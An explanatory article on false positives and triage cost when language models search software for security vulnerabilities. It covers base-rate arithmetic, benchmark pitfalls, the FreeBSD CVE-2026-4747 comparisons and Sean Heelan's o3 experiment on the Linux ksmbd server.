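# False positives and triage cost in open-ended AI bug hunting

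## What counts as a false positive when an AI looks for security flaws

In software security, a false positive is a report of a flaw that turns out not to be one. Scanning tools and human researchers produced false positives long before large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding assistants. People now ask these models to search whole programs for anything wrong. The searches find real flaws but also produce claims that are mistaken, trivial or already known, and the two can look much alike. *Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) examined 120,918 bug reports from 101 open-source projects and counted 23 reports of AI-discovered bugs in 2025 and 372 in the first nine months of 2026.

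A bug is any flaw in a program. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to do harm, such as by reading private data or taking over a machine. Maintainers, the people responsible for a software project, are often unpaid volunteers. They triage each report, which means deciding whether it is real, new and serious. Telling vulnerabilities from ordinary bugs was hard even before AI. The lead developer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, wrote in *This busy-loop is not a security issue* (2022) that the project had received 129 security reports in two years, of which 17 described actual vulnerabilities.

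Many of the flaws in this field are memory errors. One common type is the use-after-free, in which a program keeps using a piece of memory after releasing it, when an attacker may have filled it with other data. A sanitizer is a tool that builds checks into a program and stops it with an error report when a memory error occurs. These reports make memory errors relatively easy to confirm, but a missing permission check on a website doesn't produce one.

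### From candidate to CVE number

A report begins as a candidate, a flaw that the AI claims to have found but nobody has checked. A candidate is typically a few paragraphs that name a function, describe how an attacker's data reaches it and explain what goes wrong. The finder can then test the claim, ideally with a proof of concept, which is a program or input that triggers the flaw. Some finders skip this step and send the candidate straight to the maintainers. A candidate becomes a report once someone writes it up and submits it.

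curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* gives a fairly typical picture of what happens next. The reporter files the report on HackerOne, a platform for security reports, where a handful of trusted people can see it. Someone from the security team confirms that a human has looked at it. The team then investigates and either accepts the report or rejects it with an explanation. If the problem is of low or medium severity, the team asks the reporter to move it to the project's public issue tracker. High and critical ones stay private until a release with the patch is ready. For an accepted vulnerability the team also writes an advisory and requests a CVE number, the public identifier that lets everyone refer to the same vulnerability. After handling a report, valid or not, the team publishes it.

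Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities assign CVE numbers. A software supplier is often the authority for its own products, as curl is, so the people who triage a report may also decide whether it gets a number.

A careful write-up used to be a useful shortcut in triage because it often meant careful work. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026) points out that anyone can now generate a report that follows all the conventions. Liu and colleagues rated 51% of AI-involved reports as highly complete, compared with 34% of other reports. After adjusting for project and date, they found no significant difference in how often maintainers confirmed reports from the two groups.

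### Reproducing a known bug and searching for unknown ones

How easy it is to check an AI's work depends on what the AI was looking for. In hinted reproduction, the AI starts from a known bug and has to trigger it. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents 1,507 such tasks, built from vulnerabilities that open-source projects had already fixed. In the main setting, an agent (a model that can run tools by itself) receives the code from before the fix and a description of the bug, including its approximate location, type and cause. It must produce an input that sets off a sanitizer in the old version but not in the patched one, so its answer can be checked by running the input on both versions.

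The description is a hint that narrows the search. CyberGym has four levels, each with more hints than the last. Level 0 provides only the code. Level 1, the main setting, adds the description. Level 2 adds a trace of the functions that were running at the crash, and Level 3 adds the patch.

Scores on CyberGym's main setting have risen quickly. The best systems managed about 20% in 2025, and *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (Ding and Wu, November 2026) reports 85.3% for the open-weight model GLM-5.3. Ding and Wu judged that 89 of the 1,286 passing inputs triggered a different flaw from the intended one and that 10 came with too little evidence to tell. Excluding those 99 lowers the score to 78.8%. In one task, the description concerned the code that reads one kind of font table, but the model's input triggered a real flaw in the code for another kind. It passed because the patched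 version happened to fix that flaw too. A language model made many of these judgments, so the exact count needs independent confirmation.

In open-ended discovery, the AI searches a program with no answer key and no hint of where the flaws are or whether any exist. Level 0 of CyberGym comes close, but each of its programs contains at least one known vulnerability, so an agent that reports nothing has missed something. Ordinary software may contain no vulnerabilities, so "nothing found" may be the correct answer, but that result looks the same whether the code is sound or the search was poor.

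A case in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows the difficulty. The researchers gave seven models compiled components of the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, and asked them to find every valid crash. The researchers' dataset of later Microsoft fixes contained none for one of the targets, the licensing driver. GPT-6 Sol was the only model to find a confirmed bug in that driver, and it found one.

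Kim and colleagues built an automated judge to use in place of an answer key. It runs each proof of concept on four fresh pairs of virtual machines, and a language model then compares the report's explanation with the recorded crashes. Other studies rely on human reviewers or on the maintainers' verdicts. Every judge needs rules for what is valid, and those rules largely determine how many false positives there are.

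### How a report fails, and who decides

Some reports are invented, meaning that the flaw, the code or the evidence does not exist. Maintainers call this AI slop. Anyone with the source code can expose an invented report by looking for the function it names or running the supposed proof, although this takes time. A failed run alone does not show that a report is invented. Kim and colleagues rejected 58 of 334 reports, 24 because no crash could be verified, 21 because the proof of concept would not build and 12 because a required file was missing. Ten of the rejections for one model, Kimi K3, happened because the build ran past a time limit.

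Other reports quote real code but misinterpret it. For example, the AI may claim that an attacker's text reaches a database query unfiltered when code elsewhere has already cleaned it. Someone, usually a maintainer, has to trace the data through the program to check. Liu and colleagues compared maintainers' reasons for rejecting reports and found that incorrect claims were about 14 percentage points more common for reports of AI-discovered bugs than for reports with no known AI involvement.

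A report can also be technically accurate and still not describe a vulnerability. curl publishes a long list of such cases, including small memory leaks, transfers that never end and most crashes caused by a null dereference (an attempt to use a memory address that points nowhere). Its reasoning is that a malicious server can already stall a transfer, and that applications have to cope with an occasional crash anyway. Nesbitt's *Not a Security Issue* describes running AI-assisted scanners on curl. One scanner built a 150,000-line configuration file that made curl overflow its stack, and a sanitizer confirmed the crash. The scanner's output still classified this as an ordinary bug. The scanner had read curl's policy along with the code, and an attacker who can make someone run curl with a hostile configuration file can already do worse.

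In these cases the project decides what counts as valid, and standards differ. The Windows benchmark accepts null dereferences, and 70 of its 248 unique findings fall into the lowest impact class, for bugs that only cause a crash. The curl project would probably reject many findings of that kind. A kernel crash takes down the whole machine, which is a decent reason for the difference, but precision figures from the two settings can't be compared directly.

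Another kind of false positive is a flaw that no attacker can reach in practice. The dangerous code is there, but hostile data gets to it only in a set-up that hardly anyone runs. curl excludes flaws that nobody can trigger on existing hardware, and usually those that appear only when an application uses curl's functions in ways the documentation rules out. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* similarly bars AI companies that assign their own CVE numbers from assigning one if the exposed installation is unsupported or has no real security relevance, even if it is technically possible to build. This judgment is difficult to automate because it depends on how people deploy the software, which is often hard to tell from the source code.

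A duplicate is a valid report of a flaw that someone has already reported. The finder often cannot know this, since the earlier report may still be private. The maintainer or the numbering authority has to decide whether two reports concern the same flaw. Crash records alone are not enough to tell, because one flaw can crash a program in several places and different flaws can crash it in the same place. Kim and colleagues treat two reports as duplicates if one minimal fix would stop both. The CVE Program's *CNA Operational Rules 4.2.0* similarly base the decision on whether the flaws can be fixed independently. An authority that cannot tell should assign a single number.

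The same rules define a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, and behaviour with no security impact should not qualify. If the supplier accepts that a vulnerability exists, numbering authorities should do the same. If the responsible authority, often the supplier, denies it and the flaw is not yet public, the finder has to use a dispute procedure. An authority that still cannot decide after a reasonable effort should lean towards assigning a number, and it can withdraw a published record later if it concludes that there was no vulnerability. A CVE number is therefore good evidence, but not proof, that a flaw is real.

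### Precision, recall and false alarm rate

Three measures describe how well a search separates vulnerable code from sound code. In a hypothetical example, an AI examines 1,000 functions, 20 of which contain a vulnerability, and flags 60 of the 1,000.

| | Vulnerable | Sound | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 15 | 45 | 60 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 935 | 940 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of reports that are valid, here 15 of 60, or 25%. Recall is the share of real flaws that the AI reports, here 15 of 20, or 75%. The false alarm rate is the share of sound functions that the AI wrongly flags, here 45 of 980, or about 4.6%. It is much lower than the share of reports that are false (one minus precision, or 75%) because vulnerable functions are rare. Their share of all functions, called the base rate, is 2% in this example.

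In open-ended discovery, reviewers see only the "Flagged" row. They can sort the reports into valid and invalid to calculate precision, but they can't calculate recall without knowing how many vulnerabilities remain among the unflagged functions. That requires someone to have established beforehand which flaws are present, as the security company Semgrep did for a collection of open-source projects. In Semgrep's *3.5x more true positives* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8, working from a detailed prompt, reached a precision of 71.4% and a recall of 12.6%, meaning that most of the flaws it reported were real but it missed about seven of every eight known flaws.

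Published figures are often mislabeled. Semgrep's *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025) gives Claude Code a "true positive rate" of 14% and a "false positive rate" of 86%. In statistics, the true positive rate means recall, but Semgrep's 14% is precision, because it is the share of reported findings that were valid (46 of 330). The 86% is the share that were invalid. A reader who took the 14% for recall would conclude that the tool had missed six of every seven flaws, which Semgrep did not measure and said it could not. Reading the 86% as a false alarm rate would be an even larger error. The applications contained about 7,000 Python files, so the 284 invalid findings could have been spread across at most about 4% of them.

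The meaning of "false positive" can also change within one paper. *Sifting the Noise* (2026) compares AI agents that filter a scanner's warnings. In one experiment, it calculates the false positive rate from the warnings left after filtering. In the next, it scores each decision to keep or discard a warning.

Precision depends on which reports count as successes. Kim and colleagues count only unique bugs, which gives 248 of 334 reports, or 74%. Including the 28 valid duplicates raises precision to 83%.

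Reports without a verdict can change the figure further. Among the AI-discovered bugs that Liu and colleagues studied, 62% of reports had no definite answer from a maintainer. They also submitted 53 reports of their own on bugs found with AI. Maintainers had accepted 37 and rejected two, while 14 were still waiting for a verdict. The share of valid reports is 70% if the total includes those 14 and 95% if it doesn't.

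## Why precision falls when the hints are removed

Precision depends on which code an AI searches as well as on how well it searches. The same model may be right in four out of five reports when given ten suspicious functions, and in one out of fifty when it has to search the whole program. This drop follows from arithmetic, and it affects human reviewers and older scanning tools too.

### The base-rate formula

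Suppose that an AI examines N functions and that a share b of them, the base rate, contain a vulnerability. With a recall of r, the AI produces N × b × r true reports. The other N × (1 − b) functions are sound. With a false alarm rate of f, they lead to N × (1 − b) × f false reports. Dividing the true reports by all reports cancels out N:

precision = br / (br + (1 − b)f)

Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, 5 of them vulnerable, so b is 0.05%. A detector with a recall of 80% finds 4 of the 5. If its false alarm rate is 2%, it also flags about 200 of the 9,995 sound functions. Of its 204 reports, 4 are true, a precision of 2%, and reviewers must work through about 50 reports for each real vulnerability.

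If a hint narrows the search to 10 functions, one of which is vulnerable, the same detector produces 0.8 true reports and 0.18 false ones on average, so its precision is 82%. The table includes two searches of intermediate size.

| Functions searched | Vulnerable | True reports | False reports | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.18 | 82% |
| 100 | 1 | 0.8 | 2 | 29% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.8 | 20 | 4% |
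| 10,000 | 5 | 4 | 200 | 2% |

The ratio of true to false reports equals b/(1 − b), the odds that a function is vulnerable before anyone examines it, multiplied by r/f. For this detector, r/f is 80% divided by 2%, or 40, both among the 10 functions and in the whole program, but the starting odds differ. Among the 10 functions they are 1 to 9, so the ratio of true to false reports is 40 to 9, or better than 4 to 1. In the whole program they are 1 to 1,999, so the ratio is 40 to 1,999, or about 1 to 50.

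Better recall does little to raise precision. A detector that found all 5 vulnerabilities would still produce 200 false reports, for a precision of 2.4%. Reaching 50% precision at 80% recall would mean cutting false reports to 4, a false alarm rate of about 0.04%, or one false report per 2,500 sound functions. Reaching 90% precision would require about one in 22,500.

### Where the formula simplifies

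The formula treats every function as a separate test with the same chance of error. In real programs, a flaw often involves several functions, such as one that accepts an attacker's data and another that copies it without a check. It is then unclear which function is vulnerable, and a detector that reads functions one at a time may miss the connection. The base rate is also higher when counted by file instead of by function, because a file with a single vulnerable function counts as vulnerable.

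False alarms also tend to cluster. In *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran eleven tools on 24 open-source projects and parts of projects. On the multimedia project gpac, CodeQL, a conventional rule-based scanner, produced 6,345 warnings about null dereferences. Of these, 4,827 arose because the project's programmers leave out the null check when they call functions that never return null, and CodeQL flagged each of those calls. A reviewer who notices the pattern can dismiss thousands of warnings together, which reduces the work of triage but doesn't raise precision.

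The example's largest simplification is using a single value for f, which varies widely with the code and the detector. Sound code that closely resembles vulnerable code is the hardest case. *VulTriage* (2026) tested a detector on 131 pairs of vulnerable and benign functions, and the detector wrongly flagged 44% of the benign ones. That is about a thousand times the rate needed for 50% precision in the example above.

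At the other extreme, Li and colleagues had Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, search nine C and C++ projects and modules totaling about 9 million lines of code. It produced 22 warnings, of which only two were false. The false alarm rate per function must have been tiny, but a tool can achieve that by reporting very little, and nobody knows how many flaws Codex missed. On 15 Java projects it also produced 22 warnings, and seven were false. Claude Code, Anthropic's equivalent, gave more warnings on the same software, of which 74% were false in C and C++ and 82% in Java. Codex itself made most of the judgments about which warnings were false, which could bias the comparison. A human check of 621 of these judgments found 94% correct.

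These tools also had some help, since they searched each project for one type of flaw. Their precision could be quite different in a fully open-ended search.

### What a hint supplies

A hint that names a file or function raises the base rate, b, by removing sound code from the search. In the extreme case, the AI receives only the vulnerable function. Both b and precision are then 100%, whatever the false alarm rate, because there is no sound code to flag. A program that answered "vulnerable" to everything would get a perfect score. The AI can still describe the wrong flaw, but a test that records only the verdict will not detect this.

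Other hints name the type of flaw. In *Beyond True or False*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the vulnerable and patched versions of code for 114 known vulnerabilities, once with only the code and its context and once with the type of flaw added. Naming the type barely changed the number of correct verdicts, which rose from 1,172 to 1,222 out of 2,280, but the share of correct verdicts that rested on wrong reasoning fell from 34.6% to 26.1%. The rate of wrong explanations dropped from 72.5% to 52% for null dereferences but stayed at 55.8% for integer overflows.

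Wrong reasoning matters because a developer may fix the wrong line. In one of Lu and colleagues' examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly flagged a function but attributed the flaw to a harmless text-formatting call. Its explanation described the call that caused the flaw as good practice.

Descriptions of flaw types can also reduce false alarms. The detector in *VulTriage* normally receives relevant ones from a public catalogue. Without them, its false alarm rate on benign functions rose from 44% to 56%.

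Context is another kind of hint. Li and colleagues tested agents on 50 known memory leaks, then repeated the test after giving them a list of each project's functions for allocating and releasing memory. Codex's recall rose from 68% to 90%, and Claude Code's from 80% to 96%. Context can also lower f. The researchers traced 861 of the 5,896 false positives in their study to tools that had lost track of relevant code in other functions.

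Finally, a hint implies that there is something to find. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) isolated this effect by changing only the wording around the code. It tested eight models on 870 C and C++ functions, half vulnerable and half benign. In one test, the prompt included a statement that an automated analysis had marked the code as safe or vulnerable. Claude Sonnet 4.6's recall was 28 percentage points higher with the "vulnerable" label than with the "safe" label, but its false alarm rate was 32 points higher. Across the study, recall and false alarms rose and fell almost together, and precision stayed close to the 50% that a detector would get by flagging everything. The direction of the effect varied, and GPT 5.2 flagged somewhat less code when it was labelled vulnerable.

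So a general suggestion of danger mostly makes a model more willing to flag code, without making it better at telling vulnerable code from sound code. The extra false alarms are a much bigger problem in a whole program than in a balanced test. In the 10,000-function example, raising both recall and the false alarm rate by ten percentage points would give a total of 4.5 true reports and about 1,200 false ones.

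A specific suggestion is less harmful if the model can check it. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) had eleven model configurations review code accompanied by notes from an analysis tool, some of which were deliberately false. False claims that a safety check was missing never significantly lowered accuracy, and the model often looked for the check and found it. False claims that a check was present lowered the detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 points. "This line lacks a length check" may therefore be a safer hint than "this code is vulnerable", at least when the model can see the relevant code.

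### One FreeBSD flaw, with the function supplied

These effects are hard to separate because most studies differ in both their targets and their hints. A known flaw that several groups have tested is more informative, as with the Linux ksmbd flaw found using OpenAI's o3. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic presented CVE-2026-4747, a vulnerability in the FreeBSD operating system, as a showcase discovery of Claude Mythos Preview, a model available only to selected organisations. Later that year, two companies and an independent researcher each tested models on the same vulnerability.

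The flaw is in the code that FreeBSD uses to share files over a network. One function rebuilds the header of an incoming request in a 128-byte buffer. Fixed fields take up the first 32 bytes, which leaves 96. The function then copies in a credential from the network packet without checking that it fits. The attacker can make the credential up to 400 bytes long, so up to 304 bytes can spill into neighbouring memory and let the attacker take over the machine. The patch adds a length check.

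AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, responded within days. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, its founder, Fort, gave eight small or inexpensive models the vulnerable function and asked them to assess its security. He also told them that the function handles credentials from the network and that the length comes from the packet. All eight found the overflow in a single response, without tools. One of them, GPT-OSS-20b, can run on a consumer graphics card.

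Fort concluded that the surrounding system matters more than the model. On this view, isolating the function is a fair test because a well-designed system would do that first. But when the flaw's location is unknown, the system must also isolate thousands of other functions, and the model must answer correctly for those too. The eight successes measure recall on one function but not false alarms, because every model received vulnerable code. Fort acknowledged that the results were an upper bound on what the models would achieve in an autonomous scan.

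Hints do not guarantee high recall either. Fort also tested eight models on a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, a related operating system, with a prompt that drew attention to how certain numbers wrap around when they grow too large. Only one model fully explained the flaw. Qwen3 32B, which had handled the FreeBSD flaw well, labeled the code robust.

### The same function after the patch

A reader, Chase Brower, then pointed out that GPT-OSS-20b still reported a vulnerability when given the patched FreeBSD function. Comparing the two versions is a useful test because they look nearly the same but require opposite answers. Fort ran six models three times on each version and added the results to the post on April 9. All 18 runs on the vulnerable function found the flaw, but 12 of the 18 runs on the patched function wrongly reported one.

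Only GPT-OSS-120b was right in all three runs on the patched code. Qwen3 32B was right twice and Codestral once, while GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 were wrong every time. Gemma 4 31B had only one run on this code and was also wrong, so 13 of the 19 runs were wrong in total. Another table in Fort's post shows one overall verdict per model and lists Qwen3 32B as correct despite its one error, which makes the errors easy to miscount.

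Most of the false reports claimed that an attacker could get around the new check by sending a negative length. The code stores the length as an unsigned number, which cannot be negative. A maintainer would have to look up the length's definition in another file to reject such a report.

In a test with 18 vulnerable and 18 patched functions, 18 true and 12 false reports give a precision of 60%, with false reports on 67% of the patched functions. At the same error rate, a program with one vulnerable function and 100 similar-looking functions that have proper checks would produce about 67 false reports for one true report. *PatchCon* (2026) notes that a vulnerable function and its patched version usually differ only in small edits. Most sound code looks less suspicious than a patched function, so it would be wrong to apply the 67% rate to a whole kernel.

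Small changes to the test can also alter the result. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar, an independent researcher who sells a course on AI-assisted security research, reports giving both versions to five local model configurations without hints. Four, including GPT-OSS-20b, told them apart. The fifth, Gemma 4 31B, wrongly confirmed the bug in the patched version once, then cleared that version in all six repeat runs.

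The difficulty extends well beyond one flaw. Lu and colleagues found that fewer than 30% of model responses contained correct reasoning about both the vulnerable and patched versions of the same code. The strongest models they tested were Grok-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, so newer models may do better.

### From the function to the file

Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools that compete with AISLE's, tested models that had to find the function themselves. Its *Needles and haystacks* (2026) ran five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, eight times each. The prompt was essentially "find the vulnerability in this file", which still revealed that the file contained one.

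None of the 40 runs on the FreeBSD file fully identified the flaw. Two runs, both by GPT-5.4, gave the right function as their main finding and explained part of the problem. Eight others mentioned the function only after presenting a different bug, 27 missed it, and three returned nothing. If someone had submitted the main finding from each run, only 2 of 37 reports would have concerned the known flaw. Semgrep did not establish whether any of the other 35 described real bugs, so 2 in 37 is not a true precision figure, but it suggests how much checking a single file could require.

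The models did much better when they received only the function. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 explained part of the mechanism in all 16 runs, and Qwen 3.6-plus did so in six of eight. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged the function every time but never explained the mechanism. DeepSeek R1 did poorly, though Semgrep's text and tables differ on how poorly. No run earned the top grade, which required mentioning the 400-byte limit or the 304-byte overflow. Semgrep's summary, that no model found the flaws without "extremely revealing hints", fits the whole-file results better than the function-only results.

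Semgrep also argues that rediscovering a known flaw means little without a count of the false positives that came with it. That is a good objection to AISLE's first test, but it also applies to Semgrep's own test, which included no patched or otherwise sound code. Each company's conclusion also suits its product. AISLE sells a system built around AI models, and Semgrep, whose scanner uses fixed rules, recommends using such rules to choose the code that a model examines.

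### AISLE's whole-kernel scan

AISLE addressed the question of scale with nano-analyzer, a free scanner that puts every file in a program through the same three steps. A model first writes a short briefing on the file, including where outside data enters. It then searches the file for flaws, using examples of common memory errors. Finally, repeated reviews are meant to filter out false positives. The default model, GPT-5.4-nano, was the cheapest in OpenAI's range.

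The scanner replaces the human hint about where to look with more general ones, giving the model context in the briefing and types of flaw in the examples. Anthropic's method for Mythos goes further by having the model rank files on how likely they are to contain interesting bugs and then search from the top of the list. A good ranking raises the base rate of bugs in the code examined first, but the search may miss flaws in low-ranked files.

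In *System Over Model*, Fort first ran nano-analyzer on the 1,653-line file containing the FreeBSD flaw, using six models with three runs each. They found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs and wrongly reported it in the patched file in 1 of 18. For the three models that were also in the earlier test with the isolated function, detection fell from nine out of nine to six out of nine, while false alarms on the patched code fell from four to one. The filtering step, which the earlier test did not have, probably explains much of the change.

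The patched-file result measures only false alarms about CVE-2026-4747. Fort counted a run as correct if it produced no finding related to that bug, even if it raised a false alarm about another part of the file.

Fort also argued that, since the scanner handles each file separately, it would give the same result on any directory that contains the vulnerable file. This is right for recall but not for precision, because every additional file brings more chances for a false alarm.

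In the run described by clearbluejar, the researcher pointed nano-analyzer at the surrounding directory of about 50 files and 20,000 lines, using two models that run on ordinary hardware. With Gemma 4 31B, the scanner produced 157 candidates, of which 30 passed its filter. The researcher checked all 30 against the source code and found one real defect, an unrelated bug that could make the system hang. Precision was therefore 3%, even counting any real bug as valid. The FreeBSD vulnerability was not on the list because Gemma's analysis had described a length check that the code did not contain.

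With GPT-OSS-20b, 21 of 173 candidates passed, and most were again false. This time the scanner found the vulnerability, but the reviews disagreed and it was among 47 findings discarded as uncertain. The misses were partly bad luck. Gemma found the flaw in all 17 runs when the researcher scanned the file again, and the GPT-OSS-20b finding passed 11 of 14 further reviews. But if the flaw had made the first list, it would have been one of 31 entries, and nearly all the others were wrong. clearbluejar then added a filter that checks whether an attacker can reach the flawed code, which cut Gemma's 30 findings to five.

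Fort's own large test covered about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines of the FreeBSD kernel. The scan took ten hours, and model fees for it and the other experiments that weekend came to less than $100. "Hundreds" of findings passed the filter. Fort ranked them by the scanner's confidence and reviewed the top 30 to 40 with the help of coding assistants. "A number" of these were real bugs, and Fort described three. Two were in the file-sharing code, and its maintainer confirmed one of them. The third was a memory error about 26 years old that FreeBSD's security team was still investigating.

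This supports the claim that a cheap model can find real bugs in a whole kernel without being told where to look. It is unclear whether its precision is high enough to be useful, because Fort gave no exact count of the surviving findings or the real bugs. If the three described bugs were the only real ones, precision among the reviewed findings would be about 8% to 10%, although Fort's wording suggests there were more. Precision for the full list is probably lower, because the reviewed findings were the scanner's highest-confidence ones. Reviewing 30 or 40 findings is manageable, as Fort pointed out, but any vulnerabilities among the hundreds of unread findings remain undiscovered in practice.

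The two scans also show that it is risky to apply a false alarm rate from one setting to another. Gemma's run left 29 false findings in about 50 files. At that rate, 35,000 files would produce about 20,000. Fort's scan left fewer than 1,000, so its rate per file was at least 20 times lower. The scans used different models, and code that processes network requests probably contains more suspicious-looking memory operations than the average kernel file. Even at a few findings per hundred files, Fort's scan produced more than Fort chose to read.

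AISLE's commercial system has a stronger public record. Fort reports in *AISLE matches Anthropic Mythos on FreeBSD zero-days* that three of the eight security advisories FreeBSD published in April 2026 credited an AISLE researcher using the system. FreeBSD's developers accepted and patched all three vulnerabilities, which is better evidence than a company's own review. To calculate precision, we would also need to know how many candidates AISLE's staff rejected before reporting these three and how many of their reports FreeBSD turned down.

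## The o3 experiment on ksmbd and the effect of repeated runs

People who find vulnerabilities with AI seldom say how many false reports they had to read. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability*, a May 2025 post by the security researcher Sean Heelan, is a partial exception. Heelan ran the same search 100 times with o3, which OpenAI had released the month before, and counted the outcomes. Newer models have overtaken o3, but the counts still show how real and false reports add up when someone repeats a search.

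### The known flaw used as a test

ksmbd is a file server inside the Linux kernel. It uses SMB, the protocol that Windows computers use to share files over a network. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *KSMBD*, operations where speed matters, such as reading and writing files, run in the kernel, while a separate program manages user accounts. A memory error in the kernel part is serious because it can expose the whole machine. However, Doyensec's *ksmbd vulnerability research* (2025) notes that ksmbd is off by default.

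Heelan tested o3 on CVE-2025-37778, a vulnerability he had found while auditing ksmbd by hand. The bug is a use-after-free in the code for Kerberos, a system for proving a user's identity over a network. When a client with a valid session logs in again, the server releases the memory that holds the user's record. It then calls a function that should create a new record but can return without doing so. In that case, the session still points to the released memory, which other code later reads.

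To find this flaw, a reader has to work out how a client gets into that state, notice the path that creates no new record and spot the later code that uses the old record. Heelan considered this moderately difficult and thought it would take ten minutes to explain to a colleague. Tracing the code from an incoming packet to the error means reading about 3,300 lines.

### The code and the prompt

Heelan wanted to choose the code by a rule that an automated system could follow. ksmbd has a separate handler for each SMB command, and he gave o3 the one for "session setup", along with the functions it calls, to a call depth of three. He also included the code that receives requests, selects a handler and closes the connection. Without it, o3 would have had to guess how the server sets up its data, which would have led to more false positives. The total was about 3,300 lines, or 27,000 tokens (the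 pieces of text that a model processes).

The rule depended partly on already knowing about the flaw. Heelan picked the handler that contained it and chose a depth of three because that was enough to include all the relevant code. A system without this knowledge would have to search every handler and guess the depth.

In the prompt, Heelan asked o3 for use-after-free flaws and briefly explained ksmbd's architecture and threat model, meaning what an attacker can be assumed to do. Much of the rest was meant to prevent false positives. In *system_prompt_uafs.prompt*, he told o3 to write out every step from the entry point to the flaw, work out how an attacker would satisfy each condition along the way, check the argument for contradictions and assumptions, and ask for any important function that was missing. The final instruction was that reporting nothing is better than reporting a false positive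 or a hypothetical flaw.

Heelan had no idea whether these instructions helped and compared using them to "saying a prayer". The post describes no runs without them, so their effect is unknown.

### Results on 3,300 lines

o3 found the Kerberos flaw in 8 of the 100 runs. In 66 runs it concluded that there was no bug, and Heelan counted 28 false positives. These figures add up to 102, which the post doesn't explain. A couple of runs may have produced two reports each, or one of the counts may be slightly off.

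Eight of the 36 reports were correct, a precision of 22%, but all eight described the same flaw, so seven of them did not help Heelan find others. FauxLiving, replying to WalnutLum on the forum Lemmy, argued that a researcher would always rather review 40 reports containing 10 new bugs than read an entire code base, but Heelan's 36 reports contained only one bug, which Heelan already knew about.

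Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 found it in none. Heelan called o3 a two- to threefold improvement, but the difference between o3's 8 successful runs and Sonnet 3.7's 3 could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for o3's 8% success rate is about 3.5% to 15%.

### A new flaw in 12,000 lines

Heelan then gave o3 the handlers for all the SMB commands at once. Together with the connection code, they came to about 12,000 lines, or 100,000 tokens. o3 found the Kerberos flaw in only 1 of 100 runs. That drop is probably too large to be due to chance. Semgrep later saw newer models struggle similarly with whole files.

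While going through the output of the other runs, Heelan came across a report of an unfamiliar flaw, now known as CVE-2025-37899. It also involves the user's record, but this time in the code that handles logging off:

1. SMB 3.0 and later versions allow a client to attach two connections to one session. Both then share the same user record.
2. The client sends an ordinary request, such as writing to a file, on the second connection. A thread (a strand of work that runs alongside others) starts to process it. The thread marks the session as in use, which keeps the server from releasing it, but doesn't do the same for the user record.
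3. The client logs off on the first connection. Another thread waits for any unfinished requests on that connection, but not for those on the second one.
4. The logoff thread releases the memory that holds the user record, then clears the pointer to it.
5. The thread handling the file request tries to read the record. If the pointer still leads to the released memory, this is a use-after-free. If the pointer is already empty, the kernel can crash.

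Finding the flaw requires reasoning about two threads that run different functions at the same time. Heelan knew of no earlier public example of a language model finding a vulnerability of this kind. The kernel developers fixed the flaw, and its entry in the US government's vulnerability database, NVD's *CVE-2025-37899 Detail* (2025), dates from May 20.

The bug's severity is less clear. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-37899* lists three severity scores out of 10: 4.7 from Red Hat, 7.8 from NVD and 8.8 from the CVE record. Red Hat's score is based on a difficult local attack that can only disrupt the system. The highest score is based on an easy attack over the network that can also expose and alter data. In all three cases, the attacker already has some basic access.

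The new report also revealed a mistake in Heelan's fix for the Kerberos flaw. The fix cleared the pointer immediately after releasing the memory, but the logoff code already did this and was still vulnerable, because another thread could use the pointer between the two steps. Heelan went back to o3's earlier reports on the Kerberos flaw and found that some suggested the same inadequate fix, while others identified the problem with it. Using o3 from the start would in theory have led to a better fix, but with so many false reports, Heelan wasn't sure of reading each one carefully enough to notice.

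### The 1:50 ratio

Heelan put the signal-to-noise ratio at "~1:50". As WalnutLum pointed out, the post gives no count of false positives for the larger test, so the ratio's exact meaning is unclear. If it means 50 false reports for each true one, precision was about 2%.

Heelan may also have meant two useful reports in 100 runs, including the runs that reported no bug. Simon Willison (2025) wrote in a summary that the new flaw appeared in 1 of the 100 runs, which would fit this reading, although Heelan's post doesn't give that number. Precision would then have been higher than 2%. With 28 false reports, as in the smaller test, it would have been 2 in 30, or about 7%.

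### Which hints remained

Even the larger test was only partly open-ended. Heelan told o3 which type of flaw to look for and what an attacker could do, and gave it only code he had selected. He had also chosen a program known to contain flaws of this type. But the prompt did not point to the logoff code or suggest that there was a second flaw.

In a Hacker News discussion, *I used o3 to find a remote zeroday*, the commenter Retr0id noted that Heelan's familiarity with the code was a major advantage in triage. Someone new to ksmbd would have needed longer to check each report and might have dismissed the one that described the real vulnerability.

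### How many runs it takes

If each run finds a particular flaw with probability p, it misses the flaw with probability 1 − p. All n runs miss it with probability (1 − p)^n, so:

chance of at least one find = 1 − (1 − p)^n

For a 95% chance of finding the bug at least once, the number of runs n must be at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), where p is the chance of finding it in a single run. That is 36 runs at p = 8%, the rate in the smaller test, and 299 runs at p = 1%.

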